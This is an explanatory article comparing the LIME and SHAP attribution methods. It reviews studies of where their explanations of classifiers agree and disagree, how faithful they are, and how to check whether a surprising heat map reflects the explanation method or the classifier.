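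Feature agreement also depends on how many features there are. Two top-three lists picked at random would score 0.60 on average with five regions and 0.06 with 50.

None of the six measures compares the sizes of the attributions. All but one of the data scientists said the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable.

### How practitioners choose

The 25 data scientists all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their jobs at US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements. One participant described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The 84% covers disagreements between any two methods, so it doesn't show how often LIME and SHAP differ.

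Krishna and colleagues then asked another 25 people, about half of them academics, to compare pairs of explanations. The explanations came from a neural network that predicted the ratings of COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 68% of cases, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, so explanations for a typical defendant may have disagreed more.

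When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, for example that a newer paper must be better. In 23% of cases, the reason was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In another 32%, participants chose the explanation that better matched their intuition.

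Using intuition to settle a disagreement is risky because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant did better by wondering whether the data was biased when an explanation gave weight only to age and race.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents either used an arbitrary rule to resolve disagreements or had no way to resolve them. This figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as using the method with the best software documentation. Five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

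### Disagreement on tables and text

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement directly by applying LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to several models. One dataset had 4,937 defendants and seven columns, and another had 1,000 German loan applicants and 20 columns. For the defendants, Kernel SHAP used all 128 combinations of visible and hidden columns, which gives exact Shapley values. They ran LIME with 3,000 samples after checking that more would change little. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement on the defendant dataset.

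For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven columns, so any two lists must share at least three columns, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, whose data has 20 columns that can be ranked in many more orders.

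The results for the four gradient methods suggest that one reason explanations disagree is that they measure different quantities. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how much the output would change if a column's value changed slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies this sensitivity by the column's value, and integrated gradients multiplies an average sensitivity by the difference between that value and a reference value. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither of the first two methods agreed with either of the last two.

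LIME and SHAP can differ in the same way on tabular data. Suppose a model adds $1,000 to a house's price for every square metre, the average house has 100 square metres, and the house in question has 90. Without binning, LIME reports the slope, +$1,000 per square metre, because a larger house would cost more. SHAP reports −$10,000 because this house is smaller than average. The signs are opposite even though the model is linear and both results are correct. Interactions and correlated columns can widen the gap, but it can occur without them.

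Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with a model's complexity, since explanations of neural networks disagreed at least as much as explanations of logistic regressions. The house example shows why using a simple model may not remove the disagreement.

For text, the researchers explained a neural network that sorted news articles by topic. Each word was a feature, and the top 11 words made up about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is very low, though random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. LIME therefore agreed more with the other methods than Kernel SHAP did, but this isn't evidence that it described the classifier more accurately.

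### Two opposite results on images

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs. Krishna and colleagues used both methods to explain a ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the explanations. Feature agreement was 0.95, sign agreement was 0.92, and even signed rank agreement was 0.82.

Part of the reason is that an image region is either visible or hidden. Both methods estimate the effect of making it visible, so the difference between LIME's slope and SHAP's distance from the average disappears. Both methods also used the same regions, the object outlines that come with the photographs.

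Those outlines probably made agreement easy. A photograph of a cat on a sofa might have only three regions, the cat, the sofa and everything else. Three regions allow eight combinations, so the 100 samples per explanation would easily cover them all. This would explain why the attributions hardly changed after 50 samples. With so few regions, a list of the top ones may include nearly all of them, which pushes feature agreement towards 1. The result shows that LIME and SHAP can agree on whole objects, but it is weak evidence about heat maps with 50 or 300 superpixels.

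Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk (2025), in *Evaluation of Similarity of Image Explanations Produced by SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used correlation and IoU to compare the three methods' maps for a ResNet-18 trained on mammograms and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They describe the methods as "most often independent", with an average overlap of less than half. The results also differed considerably between the two combinations of network and images. LIME and SHAP also shared only a quarter of their top pixels in the mammogram study by Rafferty and colleagues.

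LIME and SHAP can have a low overlap even when they highlight the same part of an image, simply because they divide the image into different regions. Suppose both rank the cat's ear first. LIME's region is a superpixel of 1,000 pixels, SHAP's is a rectangle of 28 by 56 pixels, or 1,568, and the two share 700 pixels. The IoU is then only 700/1,868 = 0.37. Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk leave the effect of the methods' settings on the overlap to future work.

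### The same regions, samples and replacement colour

Pihlgren and Främling separated the effects of the formulas from those of the settings. They broke LIME, SHAP and three other methods into steps and combined the steps in more than 300 ways, so that they could apply LIME's and SHAP's formulas to identical perturbed samples. They explained predictions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They divided each image into about 49 regions, either squares in a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC superpixels, and replaced hidden regions with ImageNet's mean colour.

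They scored the explanations with a faithfulness measure called symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which involves hiding each photograph twice:

1. Hide the pixels from least to most important. With a good explanation, the class score stays high for a long time.
2. Hide them from most to least important. With a good explanation, the class score drops quickly.
3. Average the class score over ten equally spaced steps in each run, and subtract the second average from the first.

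If the averages are 0.45 and 0.20, the SRG is 25 percentage points. An explanation that ranked the pixels at random would have an SRG of about 0. The two runs correspond to the insertion and deletion tests, but Pihlgren and Främling cite earlier work in which the difference between their scores depended less on the replacement value than either score did.

The table gives the average SRG for LIME, SHAP and RISE's averaging method, which scores each region by the mean class score over all samples in which it is visible. "Random" sampling gives each region a 50% chance of being visible. "Extreme" sampling starts with samples that hide almost nothing or almost everything, as the standard Kernel SHAP software does.

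| Samples | LIME | SHAP | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 50 extreme | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 400 extreme | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 extreme | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

When LIME and SHAP both used thousands of samples of the same kind, their scores differed by less than 2 points. Switching SHAP from extreme samples, its default, to random ones improved its score by more than 5 points.

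The collapse at 50 random samples happens because a surrogate model for 49 regions has to estimate 49 attributions and an intercept, or one number per sample. It can then match every sample exactly, including effects that come only from the random choice of regions. Changing the samples' weights doesn't alter an exact fit, which is probably why LIME and SHAP got the same score. The simple average is steadier because it uses about 25 samples for each region. LIME's released software draws 1,000 samples and adds a ridge penalty, so it should avoid this failure on an image with 49 regions.

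LIME scored higher than SHAP with 400 or more random samples, but lower with 400 or more extreme samples. The Shapley kernel may explain this. With 49 regions, it gives a random sample with 17 visible regions about 11 times the weight of one with 24. A few unusual samples then dominate the fit and make the attributions noisier. As written in the paper, the calculation multiplies both sides of each equation by the kernel weight. In a least-squares fit, this squares the weight and makes the imbalance much worse, so some of SHAP's lower score with random samples may come from the implementation.

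The regions also mattered more than the choice between the two formulas. With square regions and the same fading of hidden areas, LIME averaged 15.0 and SHAP 14.6 across all the sampling schemes. SLIC raised these scores to 17.4 and 17.5, and giving each pixel its own attribution raised them further, to 18.2 and 18.3. Because hidden regions faded gradually towards their edges, Pihlgren and Främling could give a pixel near an edge a mixture of the neighbouring regions' attributions, weighted by how much hiding each region changed that pixel.

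The experiment doesn't show that LIME and SHAP highlight the same regions. SRG measures how well a map predicts the effect of hiding pixels, and two different maps can get the same score. If a classifier needs both the face and the ear, hiding either one first may lower the class score equally fast. SRG also uses only the order of the pixels, so it ignores differences in attribution size that don't change the order.

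The version of LIME in this experiment was also unusually close to SHAP. Pihlgren and Främling describe it as an ordinary least-squares fit without a proximity kernel, so every sample counts equally. They therefore didn't test the narrow kernels that, in the sickness example, change a symptom's attribution from +1 to nearly −3. They also write that nobody knows whether SRG reflects how useful an explanation is to people.

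### Studies that name a winner

Researchers comparing whole methods have differed on which is best. Balve and Hendrix (2024), for example, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM on mammograms and favored Grad-CAM.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, preferred LIME to SHAP for images. They explained an EfficientNet-B2 network on four collections of small pictures, including CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters. They divided each picture into 64 square patches and hid patches by replacing them with grey. They tested LIME with seven kernel widths and two versions of SHAP. The "global" version included nearly blank samples, while the "local" one kept its samples close to the original image.

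| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | Whether the surrogate matches the classifier on the original image | SHAP about level with LIME's narrower kernels |
| Local fidelity | Whether it matches the classifier on perturbed samples | SHAP behind LIME at a medium kernel width |
| Prescriptivity | Whether it still matches after enough patches are gone to change the surrogate's predicted class | Local SHAP clearly behind, global SHAP slightly behind |
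| Conciseness | Whether a few patches get most of the weight | Global SHAP behind, local SHAP about level |
| Robustness | Whether repeated explanations are similar | SHAP ahead |

Sevillano-García and colleagues conclude that SHAP concentrates too much on the original image, while LIME generalises better. But three of their five measures test how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's output. LIME fits its surrogate to make that prediction, whereas SHAP divides credit for the output among the image's regions. A low score on one of these measures, prescriptivity, matters to someone who wants to predict the effect of removing a patch, but it doesn't show that SHAP divided the credit badly.

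The settings also favoured LIME. The researchers chose 64 patches and 800 samples after experiments with LIME alone. They fitted SHAP by ridge regression, apparently without the two constraints that make Kernel SHAP match the classifier exactly on the original and blank images. With those constraints, SHAP's local concordance would be perfect.

The study's version of LIME was also quite local even with its widest kernel, and its samples stayed much closer to the original image than the released software's do. By the paper's sampling rule, it hid an average of about 1.5 of the 64 patches with the narrowest kernel and 7.5 with the widest, while the released version hides about half of the regions.

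The study argues more convincingly that global SHAP gets little information from pictures that are almost entirely grey. By the paper's formula, about one in nine of global SHAP's samples was completely grey. A better replacement value might reduce this problem, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer LIME in every setting.

On tabular data, Honegger's master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), favoured SHAP over LIME. It used three criteria to compare the methods' explanations of boosted trees and neural networks that predicted machine failures and house prices around Seattle. *Identity* requires identical records to get identical explanations, *separability* requires different records to get different explanations, and *stability* requires similar records to get similar explanations.

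LIME is at a disadvantage on identity because it draws new random samples each time, so identical records can get different explanations. Fixing the random seed would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the explanations any more accurate. Some versions of SHAP, such as TreeSHAP, calculate their values without random sampling, so they pass automatically. Random sampling and the bins LIME uses for numerical columns also make it less stable.

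Separability can penalise a correct explanation. For example, two patients who differ only in whether they have a headache should get the same explanation from a model that ignores headaches. Stability can also penalise a correct explanation if the model's answer changes abruptly at a certain age.

None of the three criteria involves checking the explanation against the model. A method that copied each record's values and called them attributions would satisfy all three. Honegger's result is therefore evidence that SHAP is more consistent on tabular data, which is useful to anyone who has to explain similar cases in similar ways. It is not evidence that SHAP is more faithful to the model.

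### When the two differ most

On images, LIME and SHAP differ most when regions interact strongly. Suppose a classifier adds 0.60 to the "cat" score if the face, ear and flank are all visible, and another 0.18 if the sofa is visible, so the complete photograph scores 0.78.

| Method | Each of the three cat regions | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.15 | 0.18 |
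| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.60 | 0.18 |

As with Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, SHAP gives each of the three cat regions a third of the 0.60, while LIME with a wide kernel gives each a quarter. LIME with a narrow kernel gives each cat region the whole 0.60, because hiding any one of them removes the full amount.

A picture of only the top region would show part of the cat under SHAP and the sofa under LIME with a wide kernel. Most people would accept the first picture and suspect a faulty classifier from the second. The sofa gets 0.18 every time because its effect doesn't depend on the other regions. With a narrow kernel, LIME ranks the regions in the same order as SHAP here but gives the cat much larger attributions. In the sickness example, a narrow kernel reverses the signs. Narrow kernels don't always change the ranking, but they can make the attributions very different when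 there are interactions.

LIME and SHAP can produce different maps if they use different image regions, even without interactions, as with the two outlines of the same ear. The difference in regions may also change which method looks better, as probably happened in the defect tests by Danese and colleagues.

Two runs of LIME on the same image may disagree when it uses few samples for many regions, as Agarwal and Nguyen found by repeating runs. If LIME and SHAP agree at least as closely as two runs of LIME do, their disagreement is not evidence of a difference between their formulas. Running each method twice with different random seeds shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone, and only disagreement beyond that needs another explanation.

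## When an explanation looks wrong, is it the explanation or the classifier?

Running LIME twice on the same image shows whether a surprising map is stable, but a stable map can still misrepresent what the classifier relies on. An accurate map can also look absurd if the classifier relies on features that make no sense to a person.

Suppose a company tests 100 cat classifiers, of which 90 rely on the cat and 10 rely on the sofa it lies on. The company's explanation method highlights the object the classifier relied on in 80% of cases and the other object in the rest.

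| The classifier uses | The map highlights | Is the map true? | Match with human marks | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Yes | High | 72 |
| Cat | Sofa | No | Low | 18 |
| Sofa | Sofa | Yes | Low | 8 |
| Sofa | Cat | No | High | 2 |

A map that highlights the sofa gets the same low score against human marks whether the classifier used the sofa or the cat. In this example, 26 maps would look wrong, but only 8 of them would come from classifiers that rely on sofas. That share depends on how common such classifiers are, so a map that looks wrong is more likely to come from one when there was already a reason to suspect the classifier.

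The two false maps of the cat are harder to catch because nobody would question them. The company could make this problem worse if it chose its explanation method by how well the maps matched human marks. A method that always outlined the cat would get a perfect score for all 100 classifiers and hide the ten that use the sofa. Real classifiers often use both the object and its background, so most cases are less clear-cut than these four.

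*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility. It lists 119 papers that compared explanations with a reference answer, and 69 of them used human annotations.

### When the human marks are the problem

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß et al., 2024) gives three possible reasons why a heat map might not match the areas people mark. The network may use unsuitable areas, the map may inaccurately show what the network uses, or people may be wrong about which areas matter.

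Müller and colleagues find an example of human error in a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, who asked people to rank 50 segments of a scene by their relevance for classifying it. People put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. New participants then saw the segments one at a time, and they recognised the scene from fewer segments when SHAP had chosen the order than when people had. Müller and colleagues suspect that the ranking task didn't capture what people look at when they recognise a scene.

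In their own experiments, they took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, blacked out all but 5% of each, and showed the same visible segments to people and to a ResNet-152 network. Some segments were places that people had looked at while classifying the photograph, and others were areas that people had outlined as most relevant. The rest came from Grad-CAM and XRAI maps of the network. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

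Twenty-four people saw a class name followed by a segment and decided whether the two matched. When they didn't match, the name was always the similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network chose among 365 classes, and its answer counted as correct if the right class was among its top five. The table gives the results for lighthouses and windmills.

| Source of the visible segment | People's errors | Network's top-five accuracy |
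|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 35% |
| What people outlined | 4.2% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |

The tasks were too different to compare the two columns directly, but results can be compared within each column. People did equally well with both kinds of human segment, while the network recognised 16 of the 20 photographs from the areas people had outlined and only 7 from the areas they had looked at, even though these areas overlapped considerably. Müller and colleagues think the network struggled because the eye movements left scattered blobs on a black background, whereas the outlines left connected shapes.

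The network also did better with the areas people had outlined than with those Grad-CAM and XRAI had picked to explain the same network. Their maps may have missed what the network uses, but the black mask may also have distorted its answers, as black patches did for the ResNet in the tests by Jain and colleagues. On offices and dining rooms, the network failed on every segment of every kind, while people were wrong in only 6% to 16% of trials. So a network that fails to recognise a small segment may still use that part of the complete photograph.

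### Snow, huskies and wolves

The best-known example of an odd explanation proving useful comes from the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They selected 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on these photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of the Inception network.

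On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore knew what the classifier used before they showed anyone an explanation.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. The explanation for the misclassified husky highlighted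 the snow. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained on photos in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. If the explanations had matched the regions people would mark, they would have highlighted the animal and probably made the classifier look sound.

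The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they looked again. That is unlikely to account for all 13 additional mentions, and Colin and colleagues later found, with a comparison group, that other kinds of heat map helped people predict what a similar classifier would do. A more serious limitation is that the students saw only a flawed classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would reject a good one because of a misleading explanation.

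Ribeiro and colleagues also found a classifier that used odd evidence even though it wasn't built to. It sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of the test posts. But LIME's explanation of one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

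New data confirmed the suspicion. The classifier classified only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects correctly. A version trained without many of the suspicious features reached 69.0%, although it did worse on the original test posts. People on Mechanical Turk with no background in machine learning could also improve the classifier by deleting words from the explanations that seemed irrelevant. Intuition works well here because a word means the same thing in every post.

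### A highlighted shortcut that the network did not learn

A map that seems to expose a shortcut can also be misleading. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the "uneven" version, on half of each in the "even" version, and on none in the third.

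Each network's score is the chance that it rates a random photograph of one animal higher for that animal than a random photograph of the other. Networks trained on unevenly spread watermarks scored 0.92 on photographs with the same pattern but only 0.79 when the watermarks were spread evenly, so they had clearly learned to use the watermark. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks scored 0.89 on both sets of photographs.

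The heat maps barely reflected this difference. One of the five methods was Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the network's gradients. On photographs with a watermark, the marked area received about twice the average attribution, whichever photographs the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained 63% of the variation in Gradient SHAP's results, while whether the network had learned from uneven or even watermarks explained only 2%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using any information about the network.

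Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP now gave the marked area less attribution with the watermark than without it, probably because it multiplies the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and a replacement value. If the replacement value is zero, pixels with high values tend to get more attribution. Similarly, a black cat loses attribution when the filling is black.

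Someone who saw the watermark highlighted in the heat map would conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. That would be right only for the networks trained on images with watermarks spread unevenly across classes. An influential 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues drew this conclusion about a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The new result shows that the heat map was weak evidence for that finding, but doesn't refute it, since the watermark did occur mainly in one class.

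But the maps for networks trained without watermarks weren't necessarily false. A watermark changes the pixels, so a network may react to it without having learned what it signifies. These networks' scores dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the photographs had a watermark. Clark and colleagues also didn't test LIME or Kernel SHAP, which hide whole regions and might behave differently.

### Tests with a known answer

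Researchers can avoid relying on human annotations by building a task or a model for which they know the correct explanation in advance. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this with circles, squares and triangles placed on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background is unrelated to the class, so the paper counts any importance an explanation assigns to it as an error.

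That still assumes the network learned the intended rule. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that a correct explanation derived from the data may not match how an imperfectly trained model works, so it favours models built by hand.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions, models simple enough to read, to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative using at most ten words per review. LIME, also limited to ten words, found more than 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME can be faithful to a model, but deleting a word from a review is far simpler than hiding part of a photograph.

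In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a harder test for images and included both LIME and SHAP. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain four-block shapes like *Tetris* pieces. In the easiest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In another task, both shapes are always present. They are both brighter or both darker than the background in one class, while in the other class one is brighter and one is darker. Neither shape alone indicates the class, so an explanation method has to account for the interaction between them.

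They used 16 methods to explain three types of model, and compared the resulting maps with random maps and edge filters. Popular methods often did no better than these, and explanations of different models for the same task could differ greatly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tested LIME on the same pictures and found that its maps got worse when it used superpixels.

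The *XAI-TRIS* benchmark defines errors strictly, though. Suppose one pixel contains part of the T plus some background noise, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the same noise. A good model subtracts the neighbour from the first pixel to remove the noise. The benchmark counts any credit given to the neighbour as false because that pixel alone contains no information about the class. But the model uses the neighbour, so a faithful explanation should include it, even though most people would probably call that explanation wrong too.

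In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti base the correct explanation on the model instead of the data. They use silhouettes of artificial birds made of a body, beak, eye, feet, tail and wings. To measure the beak's importance, they remove it and record how much the network's output changes. They also trained the network on birds with missing parts, so that a bird without a beak would resemble its training images.

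The table shows results for LIME, Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient. *Similarity* measures how much the explanation's division of credit overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is perfect. *Separation* measures how well the map distinguishes pixels that matter from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. The last column comes from a separate test on a tabular dataset with three columns.

| Method | Similarity, birds | Separation, birds | Similarity, table |
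|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP separated the bird from the background well but divided the credit badly among the bird's parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the good separation to the superpixels. The black filling probably also helped, since the background was already black. The superpixels may also explain the poor division of credit, because a plain white silhouette has no visible border between wing and body for them to follow. Kernel SHAP had the further disadvantage of using only 25 samples per explanation, compared with LIME's 1,500.

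The correct answer in this framework also depends on a choice, which is to define a part's importance as the change in output when only that part is removed from the complete input. In the sickness example, the fever would get −3, close to what LIME gives with a narrow kernel, and the Shapley value of +1 would count as wrong.

The choice matters even more for the table. Its three inputs run from 0 to 1, and the label depends on whether

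0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2)

is greater than 0.6. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure an input's importance by lowering it by 0.01. Take a record with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2. The small step lowers the sum by 0.0013 for x₁ and by 0.0037 for x₂, so x₂ looks almost three times as important. LIME and Kernel SHAP replaced hidden inputs with 0 in this test. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum by 0.49, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by only 0.08. The plain gradient measures the effect of tiny steps, so its near-perfect score was almost guaranteed, and the lower scores of LIME and SHAP don't show that they misreported the effect of removing an input.

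A common objection to such tests is that silhouettes and floating blocks are too simple to represent photographs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept this and regard their framework as a complement to tests on real data. A method that succeeds on simple shapes may still fail on a photograph. Failure is more informative because it shows that the method doesn't work on every classifier. It may still come from a peculiarity of the task, such as silhouettes without internal borders.

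### A heat map shows where, not what

If LIME correctly highlights a bird's wing, the network may have recognised the wing's shape, pattern or colour, and the map can't show which because all three are in the same place. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, encountered this problem with a ResNet18 that sorted photographs into nine groups of birds and was right 87% of the time. LIME and Deep SHAP highlighted parts of the birds' bodies, but the maps didn't show what about those parts mattered. On chest X-rays, both methods highlighted large areas of the lung, where different problems, such as fluid and trapped air, can affect the same region.

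Sani and colleagues therefore looked for causes of the network's answers among named features. They condensed the bird photographs' annotations into 26 features, such as wing shape, wing pattern and throat colour. They then used an algorithm that checks which features remain associated with the network's answers when other features are held constant. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, the algorithm most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as possible causes.

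Sani and colleagues first tried the approach on artificial images in which vertical bars and circles determined the correct answer. Rectangles were more common in images with circles, so they were associated with the answer without causing it. Even when the researchers left circles out of the list of features, the algorithm correctly indicated that something missing from the list caused the association between rectangles and the answer.

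This kind of analysis can identify a feature only if somebody has annotated it, and it describes the network's behaviour over many images rather than explaining one prediction. It also relies on statistical assumptions, because Sani and colleagues didn't edit the birds' wings to see whether the network's prediction changed.

A map can therefore look right even when the classifier's reason is strange. If most photographs of one species came from a camera that gave feathers a bluish tint, a network might learn to recognize the species by the tint. LIME would highlight the feathers, and a bird expert would find that explanation sensible.

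### Checking a surprising explanation

Suppose that LIME explains the label "cat" by highlighting the sofa. Four checks, starting with the easiest, can help to find out why:

1. *Repeat the explanation* with new random seeds and more samples. If the sofa drops out of the top regions, its high score was probably noise.
2. *Change the regions.* The sofa's region may include the cat's tail. With smaller superpixels or a grid, the credit may move to the tail.
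3. *Change the replacement value.* If the sofa matters only when the filling is grey, the classifier may be reacting to the grey patch.
4. *Edit the image and query the classifier*, for example by putting the cat on grass or removing it from the sofa.

The first three checks can show that a map is unreliable, but a map that passes them all could still be wrong. The fourth tests the classifier directly. It works best with both objects changed separately and together, because a classifier may need both or accept either. The scores for "cat" might look like this:

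| Photograph | Classifier uses the cat | Classifier uses the sofa | Classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cat on grass | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Empty sofa | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Empty grass | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the classifier uses only the cat, the map was wrong to highlight the sofa. If it uses only the sofa, the map was right and the classifier needs better training data. If it needs both, the map was incomplete but still showed a real weakness in the classifier.

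Edited images can look unnatural and therefore be unfamiliar to the classifier, so ordinary photographs of cats outdoors and empty sofas are better where they are available. One photograph is not enough, because the classifier may treat a red sofa differently from a grey one. Edits can also separate features that occupy the same part of an image, for example by removing the stripes from a wing without changing its outline.

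Sani and colleagues describe how researchers compared images of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings. The markings significantly changed how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancerous. Because the lesions were the same, the researchers could attribute the change to the markings.
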